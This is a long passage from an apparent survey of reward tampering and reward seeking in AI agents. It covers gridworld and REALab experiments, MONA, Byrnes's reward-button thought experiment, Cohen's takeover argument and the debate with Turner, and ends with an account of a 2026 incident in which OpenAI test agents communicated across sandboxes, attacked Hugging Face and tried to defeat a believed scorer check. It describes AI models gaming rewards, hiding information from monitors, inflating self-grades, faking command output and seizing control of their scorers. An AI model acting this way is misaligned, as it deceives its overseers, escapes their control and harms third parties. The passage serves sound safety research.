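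In Everitt and Hutter's grid world, the agent's reward settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. Passing a tile that represents the user corrects them. An agent that plans for changes to its reward rule ignores the other tiles that switch the settings, but it walks around the user tile. This is also a kind of tampering, because it stops a person from correcting the agent's goal.

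Designers can remove this incentive too, by having the agent plan as if the current rule will govern all its future choices, even though it may not. Such an agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings. But it also doesn't prepare for a new goal, and may put itself in a position from which it can't achieve one. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other people or machines can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

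Neither version prevents the agent from tampering with the reward function's input. In another of Everitt and Hutter's grids, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and the current reward function would reward those too. Everitt and Hutter suggest applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, because an agent can fake a diamond without believing it is real. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

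### Feedback that the agent can pick up

The designers of these grids wrote tampering into the rules. Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to arise from ordinary physics, so they built REALab, a set of three-dimensional simulated worlds.

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent always observes the true reward. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption. Their corrupt-feedback version separates the feedback a supervisor gives from the feedback the agent receives. The agent sends a query K, such as a possible action, and the supervisor replies with feedback D. The agent then receives c(S′, K, D), where S′ is the new state of the world and c is a corruption function. Because the agent's actions help determine S′, they can also change the feedback it receives. The true reward remains in the model, but only for evaluating the agent.

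REALab stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks. Moving one of the blocks corrupts the feedback for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it from then on. In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

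Kumar and colleagues describe three agents. The reward-trained agent carried the blocks around, and the imitating agent left them alone. The third received advice on the long-term value of each action and chose whichever action it expected to bring the best immediate feedback. It collected apples as intended until its route took it next to a block, then picked the block up. It did not go looking for blocks, because walking across the room brought no immediate benefit.

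Tampering also depended on the agent's capability. An agent could complete the task without learning that the blocks could move. When the blocks were too far away, agents did not explore enough to learn how to tamper, so Kumar and colleagues had to move the blocks closer in some experiments. They therefore treat REALab as a one-sided test. A design whose agents tamper in REALab is unlikely to be safe in the real world, but a design that passes may still fail where there are many more ways to tamper.

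### Feedback on an action not taken

A supervisor can approve or disapprove of an action based on its long-term consequences. But if an agent learns from approval of the action it has just taken, an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own evaluation. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) breaks this connection by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, asks for feedback on the other, and learns only from that feedback.

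Suppose an agent can collect an apple, which the supervisor rates 1, or move a block, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives on that step. An ordinary agent receives 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to move the block. A decoupled agent receives feedback on an action chosen separately from the one it carries out. If it carries out each action half the time, the feedback on either action is inflated by 5 on average. It receives an average of 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so it learns to collect the apple.

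Uesato and colleagues proved that this holds on average whenever tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. They tested the idea in REALab with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
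|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, penalized by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on protected feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better decoupled agent matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval and considering only the current step, rather than from decoupling.

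The detector did worst. It had caught every episode in which a separate standard agent tampered, but an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. The decoupled method did not depend on detection, because the supervisor in those experiments made no attempt to recognize tampering.

Decoupling depends on corruption affecting all feedback alike. If moving the block adds 10 only to feedback about moving the block, the decoupled agent in the example receives average feedback of 5 for the block and 1 for the apple, and learns to tamper. The apple would have the higher average only if the agent already moved the block less than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method can still work if actions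 that inflate only their own feedback are rare enough.

The approval was also unrealistically good. It came from a network that had already learned the task from protected rewards, and the agents trained for about 100 million steps. Human supervisors could not give approval nearly that often, and they would have to judge actions whose results they never see.

### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

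*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, uses an overseer's approval to prevent multi-step schemes. A MONA agent learns only from the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, rather than from total reward over time. Any long-term planning has to come through that estimate, so a preparatory step gets no extra reward unless the overseer expects it to be useful.

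"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" uses a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by misleading the person who gives it. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step. The approval agents in REALab had short horizons too, and they still tampered by picking up a block when they were beside one.

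One of the three experiments, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, minus a small penalty for every step. A camera is meant to end the episode when it detects the first box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but an agent that learned from one step at a time did not.

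The other experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The two training methods gave the same step-by-step rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests could influence how the model wrote them.

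In the other language-model experiment, the model summarized a loan application, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model conveyed the nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality made its decisions much less accurate. The same change had little effect on the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

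The monitor seems to have had little effect on whether the model hid nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still didn't. They think the model already tended not to mention it before this training.

MONA fails if approval depends on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from it. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this steered the copy towards the right answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to learned approval, describes the extreme case where approval reflects outcomes so closely that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

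MONA can also keep an agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't recognize. An overseer who would have taken AlphaGo's Move 37 for a blunder would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. This would have no benefit in Go, where the rules score the result correctly. MONA makes more sense when nobody can tell whether a surprising plan is brilliant or an attack on the scorer. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time did not need MONA and that developers should rely on better monitoring.

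### Language models in the old gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds in which the agent sees a reward and the researchers keep a separate, hidden score that measures what they really want. In one, the agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can also step onto a tile that puts a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered to it. In another, a simplified version of CoastRunners, the agent earns a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing around the course. The learning programs tested became quite good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores.

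Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these worlds to text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They first tested four language models without further training, giving them the grid and the available moves but no goal or reward. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible score of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, which suggests it never used the bucket.

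Çağatan and Zhao regard the gap as consistent with exploiting the bucket. The gap is weak evidence that the models were trying to raise their reward, because nobody had told them what earned it. Staying under the bucket could also have brought a visible score of about 55, far more than any of the models got. A model that guessed it should water the tomatoes may have stepped onto the bucket tile by accident and believed what it then saw.

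Good behaviour was just as hard to interpret. In a world with a tile that may switch the agent off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it did not avoid the tile, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in four of the worlds. On the boat course, the two largest models learned to move back and forth over one arrow and ended with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Finer-grained feedback and prompts that encouraged exploration did not close the gaps between visible and hidden scores in the worlds where the researchers tried them. A longer memory did not help either.

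They blame a failure to explore, since the models settled on the first trick they found that earned reward. Judging by the scores, the reward seems at least as much to blame. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed proper laps without training, got a visible score of only 24, so a model that discovered laps would have had little reason to prefer them to the trick. In another world, a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to take it. More exploration would only teach the agent that the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent.

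These training results therefore concern flawed specifications. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model in the tomato world, which involves tampering with observations. Their study shows that capable language models fail in ways already known, but it does not repeat the rocks-and-diamonds comparison, in which the goal was exact and only the agent's objective changed.

The closest equivalent of that comparison for large models is MONA's programming experiment, which had only two steps. It shows that changing the training objective can remove an incentive in a language model as well as in a gridworld. It does not show whether the resulting model would avoid tampering with its scorer in other settings. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model may pursue hacks that this training never encouraged if developers have given it a character that inclines it to do so. Uesato and colleagues likewise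 leave open whether an agent that could not profit from tampering during training might still tamper later, in situations its training did not cover.

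## The reward button: a thought experiment about an exact signal

In the small simulated worlds, researchers could state the goal exactly because a diamond was only a mark on a grid. Nobody can define a good app or an honest business as precisely. Programmers can avoid having to write a definition by connecting an agent's reward to a physical button on a wall, which a person presses only when satisfied with the agent's work.

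Byrnes examines this arrangement in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He calls it a terrible plan, but he expects people to be tempted by it and wants to know how far it would get before it failed. To give the plan its best chance, suppose the person never misjudges the work. Then, as long as the button works as intended, doing what the person wants earns the best score, so the specification is exact. But the button is part of the world the agent acts on, so the agent may be able to interfere with its own scoring.

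### How an agent comes to want button presses

Byrnes has in mind agents that learn a model of the world, plan with it, and judge their plans with a learned value function. He compares the button to an addictive drug. People get addicted by taking a drug, not by hearing that it exists, so someone has to press the button a few times before the agent will want more presses. The agent should already understand the world fairly well, and it needs to see each press, perhaps on a video feed. Because a visible press comes just before every reward, the learning algorithm can easily identify it as the thing to seek. Any other source of reward, such as a drive to explore, has to be much weaker than the button.

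He does not think this would take the millions of games that AlphaZero needed. Someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, book a table and work out which bus to catch.

A reader objected that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent might try to remove its own craving. Byrnes replied that addicts have many other desires that compete with the craving, whereas his version of the plan removes those desires first.

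Once the agent wants presses, people can offer them in exchange for work. Byrnes imagines a person giving the agent $100,000 and promising a press if it turns the money into $1 billion. The person would collect the money and wait a year before pressing, to give lawyers, accountants and the police time to discover any wrongdoing. The person would not need to understand how the agent made the money. The agent would not care about the person's welfare, but honest work would be its best way to get the press until it could manipulate the person or take the button. Byrnes concedes that an agent able to make $1 billion on its own could probably do either, so a smaller job may be a more realistic example.

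### When taking the button pays

Suppose the agent works for 100 rounds and the person presses the button for 60 of them. If the agent instead tries to seize the button at the start and succeeds, it gets 100 presses. If it fails, people shut it down and it gets none. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it yields 100p presses on average. An agent that maximizes its expected number of presses will therefore work honestly when p is below 60 percent and try to seize the button when p is above that.

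At 50 percent, the agent does its work and earns its 60 presses, and its record looks just like that of an agent that wants to please the person. At 70 percent, it tries to take control of the button. Only the agent's ability differs between the two cases, while the person's standards and the agent's desire for presses stay the same.

Greater ability could also improve the agent's honest work. If it earned 90 presses in 100 rounds, trying to take the button would not increase its expected presses until its chance of success passed 90 percent. The arrangement therefore lasts longer if the agent's skill at the job grows faster than its skill at taking the button. Judging the work more strictly can make the button less safe, because if the same work earns only 40 presses, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

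Byrnes quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which suggests a way to raise the threshold. The agent would receive reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that it could not produce itself and that people could quickly destroy if it tried to steal them. The first token would give the agent 99 percent of all the value it could ever get, the second would give it 99 percent of what remained, and so on. Suppose honest work has a 99 percent chance of bringing the next token, and a theft has a 98 percent chance of securing every future token but otherwise ends the supply. The theft is worth 0.98 of the maximum. Honest work is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone, so the agent narrowly prefers to work.

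The margin disappears if theft is slightly easier or people are less reliable. Bostrom notes that the agent may worry about its operator changing his mind, demanding more or failing to notice good work. If such doubts put the agent's chance of receiving any token at 90 percent, a theft with a 95 percent chance of success is the better choice. Byrnes adds that nobody currently knows how to give an AI such a precise goal, and he considers tokens only marginally better than a button on a wall.

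He also considers using the agent while it is still weak. It would receive button presses for proposing a better method of aligning AI, and a second copy would argue against its proposals. He expects this to fail because both copies would gain by controlling the buttons, and because persuading someone to let them onto the internet is probably easier than solving alignment.

### Whether an agent can learn what the signal stands for

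Byrnes's agent wants presses because people set up its training to produce that desire. Designers might instead hope for an agent that treats each press as information about its work and cares about the work. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent learning its goal from observations can never distinguish the reward signal from what it represents. It may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied people, and no observation can prove it wrong.

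In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. The number is always right, so nobody has to specify what a good world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses, one that its reward is the number on the box and the other that its reward is the number the camera reads.

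The agent can test the box and camera hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. If the box reads 0.4 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the box hypothesis is false. No such test can refute the camera hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera.

Designers could try to teach the agent that rewards from the paper do not count, for example by pressing a second button whenever a reward is false. But the agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the second button. Cohen thinks such corrections might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to find out whether this is true.

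The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, goes through them and the ways each might fail:

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | In the example | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | It thinks of both the box and the camera | Systems that do one narrow task without considering where reward comes from |
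| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It sees that a test is worth making | Agents designed to be pessimistic about the unfamiliar, or to stay close to human behaviour |
| It has no large bias against the camera hypothesis | It finds the camera plausible enough to test | Agents that have only ever seen a chessboard |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It holds up the paper | Agents that care only about the next few rewards, or that have stopped learning |
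| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that theory does not rule out | Some way of securing the camera exists | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | People cannot stop it | AI that never becomes this capable |

Cohen concludes that an agent satisfying all six assumptions would try to take over the world. Even when its reward was almost certain, it could use more resources to make that reward slightly more secure. It would also avoid minor tampering, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The cheating that benchmarks record in language models is mostly minor and detectable, so it is weak evidence for or against this conclusion.

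AlphaZero had no move that could reach its scorer, and the chess exception offers another reason why closed games have gone well. For a chess program that had to learn where its reward came from, "winning brings reward" would still be a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet and a computer on it that simulates chess. An agent that works with computers, cameras and people already needs most of the knowledge that the camera hypothesis requires. Open-world work therefore gives an agent both ways to reach the scorer and evidence that the scorer exists.

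Cohen does not claim that the assumptions must hold, and he has designed agents that violate some of them, but he doubts that developers will violate them by accident. Using deliberately optimistic figures, he gave only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to his argument would violate at least one assumption. These figures are his personal judgements.

### Whether agents want reward at all

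Critics reject the idea that an agent looks for the source of its reward, so they dispute the assumption that it will form hypotheses about that source. In effect they also dispute the assumption about bias, because they expect the agent to end up pursuing the task. Alex Turner makes the best-known case for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led up to it, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Later, the robot learns that the button produces reward. Turner asks why the robot would press it. Its training has given it a tendency to put trash away, and pressing the button would strengthen a tendency to press buttons. A robot clever enough to foresee this would leave the button alone, because it would expect pressing it to lead to less trash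 in the can.

Training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that want reward, though people often argue otherwise. If reward always arrives when trash goes into the can, training selects equally strongly for putting trash into the can. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not treat that as their aim.

Turner and Byrnes disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Turner's essay covers methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, whereas Byrnes writes about agents that plan with a model of the world. Both think that early experience shapes what an agent wants. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until it understands what pressing would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from infants. Byrnes's plan deliberately includes early presses that the agent can see. He also describes a version that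 hides the button and pauses the agent while someone scores each email it has sent. That agent might come to find sending good emails satisfying in itself, though he expects it would still try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

Even if Turner is right, the button may not be safe, because his robot could take control of it without wanting it pressed. In a note to the essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. Everitt and Hutter's simulated agent avoided the user's corrections for a similar reason.

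Cohen's main answer to Turner is an example in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must use its early attempts at each game to learn what raises the score and the rest to raise it. Cohen argues that such an agent is deliberately pursuing reward, and that a strategy this useful would spread to its other tasks. Turner concedes something close to this, which is that training on many kinds of task may strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, but thoughts about mazes only in mazes.

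The example shows that a versatile agent must use reward as evidence of success, but not that the agent would care more about the reward than the success. A student may study old marks to learn what an examiner wants and still be unwilling to forge a mark. Cohen would reply that an agent trained only on reward has nothing else to care about, but that claim is disputed.

Turner and Cohen also disagree about what human behaviour shows. Turner thinks people learn their values by reinforcement, yet most do not devote their lives to stimulating the brain's reward system. Cohen objects that some human drives, such as sexual attraction, are inborn rather than learned by reinforcement. If so, human restraint is poor evidence about an agent whose only source of goals is reward.

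Whether a system optimizes reward may depend on how it learns. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern told Turner that a broad range of algorithms do optimize reward. *Reward Function Design* gives a reason to doubt any general rule, because the learned value function that guides a planning agent can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar situations.

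### Evidence from language models

In an early test, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, starting with flattery, and then gave it the chance to edit the code for its own reward. It edited the code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's view, since the model had a clear opportunity to change its reward and almost always left it alone. The result does not refute Cohen's argument, which concerns agents far more capable than this model, now more than two years old.

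An attempt to take the button can fail. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) study a case where wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward, cannot fail because the model grades its own work. They first prove a result that assumes rewards run from 0 to 1, a manipulating action always brings a reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Choosing manipulation over honest work then gains at least 1 − r, whatever weight the agent gives to future rewards. If honest work brings 0.6, the gain is at least 0.4.

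They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy. In a second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the third, the reward was the grade the model gave itself.

On summarization, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it controlled the grade, but its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The models were badly overconfident even without control of the reward, and control added about 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was much lower, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 percent of the answers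 right.

The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade counted, so comparing them isolates the effect of access to the scorer. The comparison does not show that the models wanted reward. High grades always preceded high rewards, so training would have reinforced high grades even in a model with no notion of reward. Turner's account also predicts this grade inflation.

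Separating the two views requires a model that has beliefs about its grader. A model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but avoided describing how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example.

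Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, before completing a programming task that was hard to finish without it. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An early version broke its promise in 40 percent of runs if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

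The pattern also appeared in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 tests, the saved versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or over European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the others. On one such choice, training that taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

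These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning only builds habits suited to the task. Turner's essay had set aside language models that undergo reinforcement learning after their initial training. The initial training data already includes text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Højmark and colleagues also describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

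Doing what a grader rewards is different from taking control of the grader. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 did not face that choice, because the grader rewarded a finished task. One transcript comes closer to the definition. A user asked for an odd number, but the model could see from the prompt that the grader rewarded even ones, and it gave an even number. The researchers chose that transcript for its clarity, so it does not show how often this happens. Their method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

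### Whether a reachable signal is a bad specification

The thought experiment assumes an exact specification, which some researchers would dispute. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a person who presses a reward button when they see an apricot on a plate. The agent could make a convincing fake apricot, take the button, rewire it or take over the channel that carries the reward. The entry treats all of these as one problem, which is that training aims the agent at a signal when people want a result in the world. On this view, the specification was wrong from the start because it called for button presses instead of apricots, and the agent's access to the button only exposed the mistake.

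Arbital describes a toy version of the problem. During training, limits on the agent's actions ensure that only real apricots bring reward. The limits then loosen, and an easier source of reward appears. The goal is to find a training method that would lead the agent to use its new freedom to produce more apricots. One approach is to point the agent at the cause of its observations. Another is to mark false rewards for a while, in the hope that the agent learns a general habit of not interfering. In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that if a stranger began tampering with the button, an agent that wanted apricots would be more likely to keep producing them than one that had only learned not to tamper.

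Cohen's essay takes the opposite side. It considers several replacements for reward, such as telling the agent how valuable each action is, which of two actions is better, or how good the world would have been after a different series of events. Cohen argues that some of these would produce little more than an imitation of human judgement. An agent that had to learn what the others meant could still suspect that its goal was the message itself. Writing the reward function into the agent's code doesn't help either, because the function has to work on observations, which the agent can influence. Designers could avoid the problem by writing a complete model of the world into the agent, as they can for chess, but nobody can do this for the real world.

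The two sides agree about what goes wrong. Part of their dispute is only about whether a specification can count as exact if it holds just as long as the scorer works as designed, but part is about what researchers can achieve. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that observations alone will never lead an agent to favor the apricot hypothesis over the signal hypothesis. Its design or training would have to bias it against the signal hypothesis, so Arbital's project amounts to deliberately making one of Cohen's assumptions false.

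Designers can "improve the specification" in two ways. They can refine what earns a press, for example by having the person weigh and taste each apricot. This catches fakes, but seizing the button still brings the agent 100 presses, and the stricter standard makes seizing it worthwhile at a lower chance of success. Or they can make the agent count apricots instead of presses. Seizing the button would then bring it 100 presses but no apricots, so becoming more capable would not give it a reason to seize the button, unless it wanted to stop people from using the button to change its goals.

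Nobody yet knows how to make the second repair reliably in a very capable agent or confirm that it worked. For agents that could manipulate their own reward, Africa and Ting recommend designs that keep the measurement out of the agent's control.

Restricting an agent's access or foresight makes it less useful. Cohen's boxed agent works in a sealed room with its operator, which rules out most jobs in the wider economy. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little reason to plan a takeover, but it would also have no reason to accept Byrnes's offer to press the button in exchange for $1 billion, because the press would come at least a year after it had done the work.

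## OpenAI's cybersecurity test of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on a computer cut off from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of those agents seem to have been trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

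The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a named security flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, or flag. The instructions allowed only the named flaw and stated that any other method would fail, but OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that keep its public models from helping with cyberattacks.

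### From a request for help to an attack

Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all got software packages from one shared service. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in training had already used this service to leave each other notes in May. On June 27, staff following up a security alert found agents using it as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use of the service brought it down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders handling the outage had not realized that agents were communicating.

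The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Agents divided up the work, and some became coordinators who handed out assignments.

On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. Agents used them to break into the company's servers on July 11, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board around that time joined in. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of one of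 OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and by July 20 it had connected its agents to the attack.

### How outsiders investigated

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million message board entries, which they estimate cover a little over 90 percent of the board's activity between July 7 and July 13.

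This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on that same model, and the rest on an unreleased research model. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that the analysis agents sometimes lied to them.

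OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but the investigators say they note any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. They could not question the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the evidence on that subject comes from OpenAI itself.

### Correct answers the agents did not trust

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right answer to any task and received full marks. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, in which the scorer also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. They expected a model to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. Agents that had seen their flag by improper means called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the record would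 show this.

OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of this raised the agents' scores.

From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most of the activity on the board was aimed at defeating the imagined check. Agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, falsify records of their actions, and interfere with the grading. Some ran experiments on the grading process that could have ruined their own tasks, and one of these revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

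Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
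| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 acted mainly to find solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators did not check these classifications closely. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding answers online. The scorer is a more convincing explanation for the later stages, when many agents already had their flags and were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so another copy of the answer would not have helped them.

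The two reports also differ on whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The independent investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent made a command appear to produce output that it had not. These were all small tests, and no agent seems to have used the method to fake a success or to have erased evidence that it had already seen the flag. The findings conflict unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts the investigators received.

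### What a belief about the scorer can do

Submitting an improperly obtained flag would have been specification gaming, which required no access to the scorer. The agents believed the scoring rule was stricter than it was, so they turned to tampering. This belief affected them as a repaired specification might have. They still misbehaved, but directed their efforts at the scorer and its records, as the access explanation predicts.

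The incident is still not a clean test of an exact goal, because even the stricter rule gave no credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, which was the best an agent could do on such a task.

Implementing the missing check would probably not have changed what the agents did, because they were already acting as if it existed. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model of the incident, in which an agent's decision to attack depends on its belief about the check, represented by π, and not on what the scorer really does. OpenAI therefore got the drawback of a believable check, which is that agents try to defeat it, without the benefit of being able to catch them. This happened by accident, because the published description of the test did not match the scorer that OpenAI ran.

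Telling the agents that there was no check would bring π close to zero, and in the model the attack would not happen. But it would also tell them that cheating would go undetected, making the test useless as a measure of skill. The paper instead favours making detection believable, for example with a tripwire that catches forbidden activity as it happens. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to act came about a week after the message board had wound down.

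### Would removing one cause have been enough?

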